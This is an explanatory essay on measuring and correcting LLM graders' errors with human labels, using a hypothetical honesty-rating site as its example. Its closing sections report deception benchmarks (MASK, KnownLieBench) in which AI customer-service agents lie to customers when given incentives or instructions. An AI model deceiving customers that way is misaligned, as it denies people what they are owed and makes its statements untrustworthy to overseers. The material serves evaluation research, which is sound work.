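Reviewers have to label contested posts anyway, so the site may as well use those labels in its figures, provided it weights each one by the inverse of the post's chance of being labeled. A labeled post that had a 1-in-25 chance counts as 25 posts.

Take the earlier example, in which 10,000 scores included 500 that were too low and 500 that were too high, and authors lodged 330 complaints. Reviewers label every contested post, so each of those had a 100% chance and a weight of 1. They also label a random 4% of the 9,670 uncontested posts, each with a weight of 25. On average, they would find:

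| | Errors among contested posts (weight 1) | Errors among sampled posts (weight 25) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score too low | 150 | 14 | 150 + 350 = 500 |
| Score too high | 0 | 20 | 0 + 500 = 500 |

The weighted totals recover the true error rate of 10%. Without weights, the 184 errors in 717 labels would suggest a rate of 26%. The same weights work in prediction-powered inference, where the site would apply them to the differences between the human labels and the grader's scores.

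Plainspoken requires the probability that it would label a post, given whether anyone has complained, and it sets that probability itself. It doesn't require any information about why people complain or how likely they are to do so.

Labeling the contested posts does little to make the estimate more precise. The estimate's standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, almost all of it from the 387 sampled posts, and would have been 1.1 if the reviewers had labeled 717 random posts instead. Reviewers should label contested posts because the people who complained deserve an answer, but if a site only wanted the error rate, its reviewers would label only random posts.

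The same arithmetic applies when a site over-samples some scores. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), experts checked 135 grades of each type, 15 from each of nine models. The researchers spread these across the grader's score levels so that enough uncommon grades were checked. The paper cautions that the agreement figures describe this sample, not the grader's average agreement over everything it graded. Weighting the items by how common each kind of grade is overall would estimate that average.

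Weighting can't correct for posts that have no chance of getting a label. Suppose Plainspoken had only the complaints, and knew that authors contest 30% of scores that are too low and 2% of correct ones. It could work out that 150 / 0.30 = 500 scores were too low and 180 / 0.02 = 9,000 were correct. That leaves 500 of the 10,000 posts unaccounted for. They might all have scores that are too high, or they might have correct scores and authors who never complain. Either way, the site would get the same 330 complaints. The automatic zeros in Texas left the same kind of gap in that state's audit. A site can avoid this gap by giving every post some chance of review, however small, but a very small chance means a very large weight and a noisy estimate.

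### How many labels can a grader save?

If a site can generate as many grades as it likes, the most that its grader can multiply the value of its human labels is:

greatest saving = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. A correlation of 0.5 makes each label worth 1.33 labels, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it worth 5.3. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no grades no unbiased method can do better, as long as people label a simple random sample and nobody knows the grader's error rates beforehand. PPI++ reaches the limit, so a cleverer formula wouldn't help.

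Their best-known result concerns new AI models that may be better than the model grading them, which are the models developers most want to grade cheaply. If the grader agrees with the true verdicts no more often than the new model answers correctly, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so using the grader helps at most as much as doubling the number of labels.

On Plainspoken, the equivalent of the new model's accuracy is the share of posts that are honest. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with people on exactly that share, so the limit applies to any grader that is no more accurate than one that passes everything. This is the same as saying that at least half of its flags are wrong, since each correct flag gains one agreement and each wrong flag loses one. The reason for the limit is then easy to see from another way of writing the correlation:

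ρ² = (share of flags that are right + share of unflagged posts that are honest − 1) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If no more than half of the flags are right, the first bracket is at most 0.5. The second is at most 1. So for any grader better than chance, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the saving is at most 2.

The actual saving can be much smaller:

| Grader | Share of flags that are right | ρ² | Greatest saving |
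|---|---|---|---|
| Typical grader in the Singapore study | 34% | 0.06 | 1.06 times |
| The first section's example, with 10% of posts dishonest | 44% | 0.24 | 1.3 times |
| This section's example, with 20% of posts misleading | 67% | 0.43 | 1.75 times |

The grader in the last row doesn't meet the condition for the limit of two, but its figure is still below two. Agreement rates are a poor guide to how many labels a grader would save. The Singapore grader is correct about 91% of the time, but it would save almost none.

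Dorner and colleagues found the same thing with real models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the greatest saving stayed below a factor of two unless a leading model graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers. The savings rose somewhat when the grader gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than its grader.

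Those graders date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones are better. The limit is mathematically proven, but it applies only under a condition that a better grader may not meet. Dorner and colleagues show that if the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit rises from a twofold saving to a fourfold one. The short-answer grader that Chauhan and colleagues tested had a kappa of about 0.95 with human markers on a balanced sample. If its correlation with them was about the same, the greatest saving would be roughly tenfold. But that grader had reference answers, and nobody has shown that a grader can do nearly as well on honesty.

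Small studies may not reach the limit. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations with 1,000 graded items and between 15 and 200 human labels. When ρ² was below about 0.2, each human label used with the grader was worth less than 1.25 labels used without it. The paper recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, the level at which every type of data tested passed 1.25.

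The proof also doesn't apply if a site samples unevenly. If the grader is reliable on short posts and erratic on long ones, reviewers should label more of the long ones and weight the results. In a worked example from *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), reviewing 30% of one group of items and 9% of another takes 195 human reviews to reach a target precision. The best pair of percentages reaches it with fewer than half as many. The reduction depends on knowing where the grader is reliable. Dorner and colleagues tried prediction-powered inference within groups and found that, for the strongest models, it rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half compared with ordinary sampling within the same groups.

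The other way to get around the proof is to reuse labels. The regression in the Singapore study did this by applying the grader's error rates on five models' feedback to a sixth model. Reuse can save far more than half of the labels, because a new model needs none of its own. It worked in that study, but the same method put the wrong model ahead in Fiedler's biology test. A site that reuses labels therefore has to label some posts from each new group first to check that the grader's error rates still hold, which reduces the saving.

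## How is the grader itself revised?

The corrections in the previous section fix totals but leave the bus-lane post with its score of 81, and the next post with a similar omission will probably score just as high. To prevent that, Plainspoken has to change the grader or convert its scores. The options range from a short conversion table to retraining the model. It makes sense to try the simpler options first, because they need fewer labels and the site can easily inspect and undo them. All the options learn from people's labels, so they can also reproduce the errors in those labels.

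### Converting the scores

The smallest change leaves the grader alone and converts its scores using a curve fitted to human scores. The curve can never fall, so a post that the grader rates higher can't get a lower converted score. This method, called *isotonic regression*, starts from the average human score at each level of the grader's score. Wherever an average is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two levels, repeating until no average falls.

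Suppose reviewers score 200 random posts from 0 to 100:

| Grader's score | Posts | Average human score | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 38 | 38 |
| 41–60 | 40 | 63 | 59 |
| 61–80 | 80 | 57 | 59 |
| 81–100 | 50 | 74 | 74 |

The third and fourth averages are in the wrong order, so both levels get their combined average, (40 × 63 + 80 × 57) / 120 = 59.

The curve lowers the bus-lane post from 81 to 74, still far above the 40 that reviewers would give it. An honest post that scored 81 also drops to 74, because a curve can't separate two posts that the grader scored the same. It can correct a grader that is too harsh, too lenient or scores too close to the middle of the scale. In the essay study described in the first section, 30 to 100 labels were enough for most of that correction.

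A few hundred disputes would be enough to fit a curve, but they don't represent scores across the site. In the earlier example, reviewers upheld 150 of 330 complaints, all from authors who wanted higher scores. If each successful complaint raised a score by 20 points, the average disputed score rose by 150 × 20 / 330 ≈ 9 points. A curve fitted to those disputes would raise scores across the site by about nine points, even though the grader had no overall bias. Plainspoken should fit the curve to its audit sample, or weight the disputes as the previous section describes.

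### Adding features of the text

A curve treats all posts with the same score alike, but a grader may be too harsh on long posts and too lenient on short ones. Bridge, a statistical model from Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, estimates such differences. It assumes that people and the grader respond to the same underlying quality, but that other features of the text also shift the grader's score:

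grader's score = β × human score + γ × feature

The model works with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where a probability of 50% becomes 0. Fitting it takes three steps:

1. Get the grader's probability for each possible rating, either directly from the model or by asking it 50 times and counting the answers.
2. Convert those probabilities into one number for each text.
3. Find the values of β and γ that best predict the human ratings.

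Suppose Plainspoken finds that β = 2, so the grader is twice as extreme as people, and that γ = −0.8 for length, so it marks long posts down. The grader gives a post a 50% chance of being honest, and the post is one standard deviation longer than average. The corrected log-odds are (0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4, or a 60% chance that a person would call it honest.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested six graders on 2,780 chatbot answers that people had rated on a five-point scale, and on 5,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. They fitted the model without text features to between 20 and 320 human labels. It beat the graders' raw probabilities on accuracy, calibration in the forecasting sense, and how much probability it gave to the rating people chose. It also did better than ordinary logistic regression on the five-point ratings and at least as well on the pairs. So a few hundred labels are enough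 for the basic correction, but the researchers warn that text features are harder to use when labels are scarce.

They then estimated the effects of features such as length, tone and formatting. In both datasets, all six graders scored long answers lower than people did, relative to other answers. Graders may still favor length too much, as is often said, because people may favor it even more. On Chatbot Arena, people also gave more credit than the graders did for creative, engaging answers, and less for bold text.

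The model treats people's ratings as the target, so it can't separate the grader's bias from the raters'. If most of Plainspoken's raters oppose the bus lane, and one feature records which side a post takes, γ will make the grader look too kind to supporters. It would do the same if the raters were fair and the grader did favour supporters. The estimate is still useful for choosing which posts to examine, and reviewers should check some of those against documents before anyone applies the correction.

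### Learning how each person rates

Bridge describes an average rater, while *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) predicts each person's ratings separately. Its grader, an older version of GPT-3.5, answers nine questions about a conversation between a user and an AI helpdesk. Eight are about particular qualities, such as whether the replies cite sources, and the ninth is about the user's overall satisfaction. A small neural network uses the grader's probabilities for all nine answers to predict how a given rater would answer. Some of the network's weights are shared by all raters, and the rest are specific to each rater.

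The researchers trained the network on 741 sets of ratings from 24 professional annotators, an average of 31 each, for conversations with simulated users. They then tested it on 223 conversations that 13 of the annotators had themselves held with the helpdesk. These are the results for predicting satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Prediction | Typical error | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
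| The same score for every conversation | 0.82 | – |
| Grader's own satisfaction score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| That score, adjusted for each rater | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine answers, same weights for everyone | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All nine answers, weights for each rater | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Asking the grader directly worked worse than giving every conversation the average score. Asking narrower questions helped a lot, which is a reason for Plainspoken to ask its grader separately about problems such as missing facts and misquoted sources.

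The last row is hard to interpret, because the error looks too small for such a weak correlation. This is clearest on the simulated conversations, where the network had a correlation of 0.40. If the error and the correlation were both calculated over all the ratings, the error couldn't be below 0.82 × √(1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.75, but Hashemi and colleagues report an error of 0.40. Perhaps they calculated the correlation separately for each rater. If so, much of the improvement comes from learning that one person usually gives 4s and another 2s, and less from learning which conversations were good.

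A few hundred disputes would be enough for this method only if they came from a small group of people. If 300 people file 330 disputes, the network has about one example per person and can't learn anyone's habits. The method would suit a regular panel of reviewers better.

The network is designed to predict a reviewer's scores, so it reproduces her bias. If she marks down every post that supports the lane, an accurate prediction of her next score will reflect that. Her bias affects only the predictions made under her name, and the site can compare those with other reviewers' predicted scores before it decides whose to use.

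### Correcting groups that nobody has named

A grader's confidence can be right on average but wrong for every group of posts. Suppose it gives each of 100 posts a 70% chance of being honest, and 70 of them are. If 40 of the 50 long posts and 30 of the 50 short ones are honest, it should have given the long posts 80% and the short ones 60%. *Multicalibration* means making a grader's confidence match its accuracy within many such groups at the same time.

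*A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026) applies this to graders that choose the better of two answers. Its method, CaLLM, asks the grader how confident it is that the first answer is better. In the main tests, the same model also turns each answer into numbers that represent its content and style. A program then uses those numbers to find kinds of answers where the grader's confidence differs systematically from people's choices, and adjusts the confidence for those answers. The site can name groups for the program to check, but doesn't have to.

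The paper tests CaLLM on five datasets of 709 to 73,900 pairs for three known biases: favouring an answer because of its position, its length, or the model family that wrote it. Without being given these groupings, CaLLM reduced the three errors by about 64%, 60% and 46% on the median dataset, compared with at most 36%, 22% and 31% for existing methods. Some of those methods use no human labels. Methods that use the same labels to learn one correction for all answers are a fairer comparison, and CaLLM beat all of them too. Agreement with people's choices rose by 4.6 percentage points on average.

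The gains were largest on the big datasets. The remaining error for position was 2.8% on the dataset with 73,900 pairs and 13.4% on the one with 709. Naming the groups reduced the remaining errors, and cut those for length by about a third on average. With a few hundred labels, Plainspoken would probably do better to name two or three groups it already worries about than to let the program search for groups.

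The automatic search can also easily learn a bias without anyone noticing. If raters mark posts down for supporting the bus lane, the grader will appear too lenient on those posts, and the program will correct for this even though nobody typed the words "bus lane". The grader's agreement with the site's raters would then rise. Before using such a correction, the site should compare the average score change for posts on each side and have reviewers check some of the posts whose scores changed most.

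### Rewriting the rule

If people disagree about what the grader is supposed to do, none of these methods helps, and the site has to revise the rubric.

People often can't write a good rubric until they have graded some examples. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners using a tool for building AI graders. The practitioners needed criteria to judge the outputs, but their criteria changed as they judged, which the researchers called *criteria drift*. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list beforehand.

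The bus-lane dispute shows how this could happen on Plainspoken. The rubric takes points off if an author leaves out "a known fact" that would change a reader's mind. One reviewer thinks this means known to the author and clears the post because nobody has shown that he remembered the holidays. Another thinks it means publicly known and marks the post down. Both have followed the rule. After arguing about it, they replace it with two:

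- If a post compares figures from before and after a change, it should mention any other public event that could easily explain the difference. Otherwise, label it "missing context".
- Use the label "dishonest" only if a document shows that the author knew about the omitted fact.

The grader can now apply the first rule by checking the school calendar, without guessing what the author was thinking. The second rule leaves the accusation to reviewers, who can read the committee's minutes.

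The change to the rubric makes some older labels wrong. Suppose Plainspoken has 200 labels from before the revision, and 40 of them concern before-and-after comparisons. Reviewers recheck those 40 and change 12, which is 6% of all the labels but 30% of those the new rule covers. If the site kept the old labels, it would teach the grader the old rule on those posts, and a grader that applied the new rule perfectly would appear to make 12 mistakes. Each label should record which version of the rubric the reviewer used, so that the site can find the ones to recheck.

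Reviewers' standards can also drift without anybody changing the text. To detect this, Plainspoken could mix 30 early posts into a later batch and see whether the same reviewers label them differently. If most of the changes go in one direction, the reviewers' standard has probably moved, but if they go both ways about equally, the reviewers are more likely inconsistent.

A rubric needs far fewer disputes than a statistical model, since one good dispute can expose a badly written rule. But the site fixes only the rules that people complain about. If opponents of the lane file most of the disputes, the rubric may fill up with rules about omissions that supporters tend to make. Before adopting a rule, the staff should write a post that argues the other side and has the same fault, then check that the rule catches it too.

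### Changing the prompt

The new rule then has to go into the grader's instructions. The obvious temptation is to have another model expand it into a long, structured prompt. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, compared five ways of giving a grader its rubric. They measured the average difference from experts' scores on student essays, biology answers, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and chatbots' responses to harmful requests. For GPT-4.1, the average errors, as a percentage of the scoring scale, were:

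| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric in one prompt | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| One question per item | – | 14.4 | 8.6 | – |
| Rubric split into weighted criteria | 13.6 | – | – | 23.5 |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |

The original rubric in a single prompt performed best or close to best everywhere. Asking about one item at a time seemed to help smaller models with the biology answers, but most of those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

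The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks. Dev and colleagues optimised the prompts on examples that AI models had written and scored, and they suspect the prompts fitted those examples too closely. On the DNA task, four models had exactly the same average error with the optimised prompt, which suggests that the prompt broke the grading, perhaps by making every model give the same score. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a site optimised its prompt on a few hundred human corrections.

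A study of British universities did use human marks. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 psychology essays with 27 prompts each. The prompts varied in three ways:

- **Criteria:** none, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- **Calibration:** none, the usual share of essays in each grade, or those shares plus a warning that language models bunch marks in the middle.
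- **Method:** a direct mark, a mark for each criterion first, or a grade band first and then a mark within it.

The choice of prompt and model greatly affected accuracy. At one university, the best combination had a typical error of 5.8 marks and the worst 10.9, while giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of 7.0. But the best prompt differed between models and between universities. The researchers also chose the best combinations using the same essays they measured them on, so the gap would probably be smaller on new essays.

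The full study, *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), chose one prompt for each model in this way and tested it on 608 other assignments. All three prompts included the frequency of each grade, and GPT-5.4's also included the warning. Even so, every model gave the weakest work too many marks and the strongest too few. Averaging the models' marks didn't help, because they shared this error. Agreement with human markers, measured by a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, was at best 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan.

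None of the winning prompts contained the full rubric, and two contained no criteria at all. Plainspoken still has to include its rule, because a model's training data probably contained plenty of marked essays, but the model can't infer from them what one website has decided about school holidays.

Some of the bunching is what a sensible grader would do if it couldn't tell good essays from bad ones very well. At Nottingham, human marks had a standard deviation of 6.8. Suppose a grader's marks correlate with them at 0.47, roughly the low end of the published figures for pairs of human markers. There are three ways to set its marks around the right average:

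| Grader's marks | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Everybody gets the average | 6.8 |
| Spread as widely as human marks | 6.8 × √(2 × (1 − 0.47)) ≈ 7.0 |
| Spread about half as widely | 6.8 × √(1 − 0.47²) ≈ 6.0 |

Stretching the grader's scores to match the spread of human scores would make them less accurate than giving every post the same score. If Plainspoken's grader scores nearly every post between 55 and 75, telling it to use the whole scale may only magnify its errors. Giving it a calendar lookup, or another way to find what the author left out, would help more.

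Another option is to put settled disputes in the prompt as examples, but the evidence for this is mixed. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) found that five examples raised a small model's weighted kappa from 0.29 to 0.60 on exam answers from a data-mining course, and that more than five made it worse. Maia Polo and colleagues got poor results from examples, and Hashemi and colleagues found no significant benefit in a pilot.

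With a few hundred adjudicated disputes, Plainspoken could compare a handful of prompts and choose a few good examples. In such a small set, each example can strongly affect the grader. If four out of five show a post in favour of the lane losing points, the grader may learn to take points off such posts. Pairs of examples showing the same fault on each side of the debate would be safer. The site should also avoid choosing the prompt that best matches the people who complain, since it may simply be biased toward their opinions.

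### Retraining on corrections

The heaviest change is to retrain the model whenever people have corrected enough of its scores. Raikote and colleagues built a system that does this for short exam answers:

1. Train a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on old answers that teachers have graded.
2. Adjust its confidence to match its accuracy on another set of graded answers.
3. Accept its grade when its confidence is above a threshold, and send the other answers to a teacher.
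4. Retrain the model on the teacher's grades, mixed with some old examples so that it doesn't forget them.
5. Adjust its confidence again and go on to the next batch.

Step 2 uses *temperature scaling*, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives one grade a probability of 80% and another 20%, T = 2 puts them in the ratio √0.8 to √0.2, or about 67% and 33%. The same grade is still the most likely, but the system is more likely to consult a teacher.

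The paper's abstract says that the system graded 35–65% of answers automatically with a weighted kappa of at least 0.80, which it describes as expert quality. The detailed results are less impressive:

| Dataset | Share graded automatically | Weighted kappa on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data mining | 35% | 0.88 |
| School science, three rounds | 36%, 43%, 48% | 0.76, 0.41, 0.72 |
| Engineering, last round, threshold 0.5 | 90% | 0.67 |
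| Engineering, last round, threshold 0.8 | 45% | 0.84 |

The system reached 0.80 on two of the three datasets, and on the engineering answers only with the stricter threshold. School science was the hardest test because every question was new to the model.

It is also unclear how much the corrections improved the model. In the first data-mining round, it accepted 97.7% of 130 answers, which left about three for a teacher to correct. After retraining on those and a few similar old examples, it accepted only 35% of the next batch, and kappa on the accepted answers was 0.88, up from 0.46. Three corrections seem unlikely to explain that improvement. More of it probably came from the old examples or from accepting grades more selectively, as kappa on the rejected answers was only 0.54.

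When the researchers left out those old examples, the weighted kappa fell to 0.025, so the model had practically lost the ability to grade. If Plainspoken retrained its grader on a few hundred disputes alone, the grader might get worse even if every correction was right.

Two other problems would matter more on a live site than in this experiment, which used existing grades from the datasets in place of teachers. People correct only the answers the model is unsure about, so it never learns from its confident mistakes. The system also readjusts its confidence using the answers it accepted, which no teacher would have marked in real use. Treating its own grades as the correct ones would be circular. Auditing a random sample that includes confident grades would solve both problems.

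Retraining also offers the most ways to learn a bias, because the model can use anything in the text. It can learn a bias even from complaints that are all correct. Suppose people write 100 posts for the bus lane and 100 against it. Twenty posts on each side mislead readers, and the grader misses all 40. Opponents of the lane are more active and report 16 of the misleading posts from supporters, while supporters report four from opponents. Reviewers correctly uphold all 20 complaints.

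If the site labels those 20 posts "misleading" and treats the other 180 as honest, then 16% of the posts for the lane and 4% of the posts against it have the label, although 20% of each group is actually misleading. A model trained on these labels can predict them better by treating support for the lane as a sign of dishonesty, even though nobody made a false complaint.

Plainspoken can avoid some of this by never treating a lack of complaints as proof of honesty. It should train on posts that reviewers have labelled, including some chosen at random, and weight the disputed posts so that neither side dominates. With only a few hundred disputes, I expect the rewritten rule and a calendar lookup to improve the grading of the bus-lane post more than retraining would.

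## How can a calibrated grader be tested?

Once Plainspoken has rewritten its rule and adjusted its grader, it first tests whether the grader has improved by using the held-out set, a few hundred random posts that played no part in the adjustments. Reviewers and the grader each label these posts, and the site calculates kappa. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how well two reviewers agree with each other. A kappa of 0.65 would be poor if the reviewers reached 0.90, but very good if they reached only 0.60.

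For *EUDAIMONIA*, six people labelled 90 responses, with two people labelling each one. The grader's kappa with people was 0.71, close to the 0.76 between two people. But the grader's agreement varied a lot from person to person. On one set of 30 responses, its kappa was 0.77 with one annotator and 0.43 with the other.

A second study used 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine rules. Overall, kappa was 0.65 between the grader and a person and 0.73 between two people. On the rule against unsolicited flattery, the figures were 0.44 and 0.76. The two people agreed on 18 of the 20 flattery responses, but a sample that small is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Two graders from other companies did even worse on flattery, though, so the grader's weakness is probably real. Plainspoken should compare the two kappas for each line of its rubric, because a decent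 average could hide one line that the grader can't apply.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison for 54 graders, which marked 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right. Three trained annotators marked the same answers, and the average kappa between them was 0.80. The researchers first dropped every grader whose scores had a correlation below 0.80 with the annotators' average, which left 36. Of those, 27 also had a kappa close to or above the annotators' own. The other nine put the answers in roughly the right order but too often gave different marks, as a consistently harsh grader would. The graders and annotators all had a reference answer to mark against, so the study isn't evidence that graders can match people on honesty.

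Four of the graders agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another. Han and colleagues suggest that these graders could be either more reliable than people or too simple in their judgments. The first is quite possible. If two reviewers are each right on 90% of posts and make independent errors, they agree on 82%. A grader that was always right would agree with each of them on 90%. So if errors are independent, a grader that agrees with people only as often as they agree with one another is about as accurate as one person, and a more accurate grader should agree with them more often.

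### Can the grader replace a reviewer?

Two kappas side by side don't tell a site whether the grader is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes or no:

1. At least three people label a random sample of items, typically 50 to 100.
2. Set one person aside. For each item, check whether the grader or that person agrees with more of the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
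3. Calculate the share of items on which the grader did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the grader. The grader wins if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin exists because human annotators cost more than AI graders. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the grader would replace crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

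The choice of margin can decide the result. Imagine that three reviewers label 100 posts, and the site sets aside one of them, Dina. She agrees better with the other two on 22 posts, the grader does on 18, and they tie on 60. Dina's share is 82% and the grader's is 78%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.063, so the test statistic with the margin for experts is:

(0.82 − 0.78 − 0.20) / 0.063 ≈ −2.5

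That is a clear win for the grader. With the margin for crowd workers, the statistic is about −0.9 and it doesn't win. A grader that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but may still be slightly worse than the people it replaces.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed on features related to colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support for LGBT teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity, and all failed on four of the other nine qualities.

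The test needs the same people to label the whole sample, which is difficult for a site whose volunteers each read a few posts. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their software draws three human labels for each item and measures how well the labels agree, using a statistic similar to kappa. It then swaps one of the three for the grader's label and measures again. It repeats this hundreds of times on resampled items, and the grader passes if agreement stays within an allowed loss in at least 95% of the repeats:

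allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among people)

If people agree at 0.40, the allowed loss is 0.06, so agreement with the grader included has to stay above about 0.34.

With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95, but some of that increase may be luck, because the researchers chose the prompts using the same items used for the test. No model passed on a dataset about persuasion, where agreement among people was 0.31 and swapping in even the best grader cut it to 0.18.

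Omar and colleagues checked the test itself on one set of images whose labels were known independently. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

If people barely agree with one another, a grader that guesses at random can pass the test, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement among people is at least 0.2. A grader that copies the opponents' labels will also probably pass if most volunteers oppose the bus lane. Plainspoken could run the test separately among opponents and supporters, but it would then need at least three labels per post from each side.

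### When people share a mistake

A grader scores higher on all these tests when it agrees with people, even if they are wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as "honest" and "dishonest", a grader that always gives the annotators' majority verdict gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing graders. So if most annotators overlook missing facts, a grader that overlooks the same facts still gets a perfect score.

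For example, 20 of 100 posts might be misleading, ten because of a visible fault and ten because of an omission that no reviewer notices. The reviewers all flag the same ten posts, so the kappa between them is 1. A grader that flags only those ten also has a kappa of 1. A grader that flags all 20 agrees with the reviewers on 90% of posts, and chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 74%, so its kappa is:

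(0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.62

The only grader that makes no mistakes gets the lower score.

Omar and colleagues say that bias shared by people and models limits every test that relies on human labels. When they simulated such a bias, their test still passed fewer than 5% of the models that were worse than people. That is reassuring about the bias they simulated, but a site can learn how much bias its own reviewers and grader share only by testing them on posts whose correct labels don't depend on anyone's opinion.

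### Posts with a known answer

Plainspoken's staff could make such posts by taking 50 honest posts that quote the council's report and writing a second version of each that misquotes it. If the grader flags 45 of the altered posts and four of the originals, its sensitivity to this fault is 90% and its specificity is 92%. The two posts in each pair have the same topic, style and conclusion, so the grader can't do well by marking down clumsy posts or one side of the debate.

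A text search would catch most altered quotations, so the staff should concentrate on planting faults that a search would miss. They could quote the report accurately but cut the sentence that limits the 20% figure to one route, or remove the sentence in which an author mentions the school holidays. Real authors may hide their omissions better than the staff do, so the grader probably catches a larger share of planted faults than of real ones.

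Insincerity is harder to plant, because the site has to know what the author believes. The site could tell an AI model to deceive, then label everything the model writes as dishonest, but models don't always obey. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customers' complaints. In one setting, the agents have instructions to deny customers something they are owed and to invent a reason. Llama 3.1 8B lied in at least 94% of these conversations. GPT-5.5 never lied, so labelling its conversations as dishonest would have been wrong every time.

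A better method is to first find out what the model believes. The MASK benchmark, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues released in 2025, elicits a model's belief and then puts the model under pressure to say something else. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, but it is merely wrong if it repeats a falsehood it already believed. The hint experiments described earlier are similar, except that the tester plants a cause for the model's answer instead of eliciting a belief. On Plainspoken's topic, a tester could ask a model whether the council's report covers all buses, and then have it write a leaflet for the lane's supporters.

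MASK tests single statements. KnownLieBench extends the idea to whole conversations:

1. The model reads a company's policy and a customer's record, and answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. If it answers wrongly, the conversation doesn't count.
2. The same model then deals with the customer. Its private instructions might say that refunds to a customer's card will count against its performance, without mentioning lying.
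3. A grader, GPT-5.1, reads the conversation and looks for a false claim. The claim counts as a lie only if the grader quotes it and software finds the quotation among the agent's own messages.

Across 18 models, agents lied in about a quarter of conversations when they had only the incentive, and in about 69% when instructed to lie. The first step is limited because it covers only what the customer is owed. An agent might also invent a fee or a deadline, and the neutral question doesn't show what it believed about those. In about a third of the incentive conversations that counted as lies, the agent told the customer at some point about the option they were owed. Without those conversations, the rate of lying for the 15 models with saved transcripts falls from 21.9% to 14.7%.

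### Choosing a grader by its errors

KnownLieBench also had to show that its grader could recognise a lie. Two people independently labelled 60 conversations without seeing any grader's verdict, then settled their disagreements. The researchers used 30 while developing the grading prompt and held out the other 30, which were labelled only after the prompt was final.

A grader had to meet two conditions on both sets. Its kappa with the human labels had to be at least 0.70, and its "false-positive rate" could be at most 15%. That term usually means the share of honest items that a grader flags, but here it means the share of the grader's flags that people rejected. Two of the five candidates qualified:

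| Grader | Kappa, development set | Kappa, held-out set | Flags that people rejected | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 9.3% | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 2.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.6% | No |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.58 | 0.86 | 11.0% | No |

Blind labelling and a fixed entry rule are both worth copying, but the sets were too small. Every candidate did better on the held-out set, although graders usually do worse on new items, so the held-out conversations were probably easier. Gemini agreed with people perfectly on one set and failed on the other. If a grader agrees with people 90% of the time and chance agreement is 50%, its kappa is 0.80, and with 30 items the standard error is:

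√(0.9 × 0.1 / 30) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.11

Such a grader would fall below 0.70 on a given set nearly one time in five, and on at least one of two sets about a third of the time. With 150 items per set, the standard error would be about 0.05.

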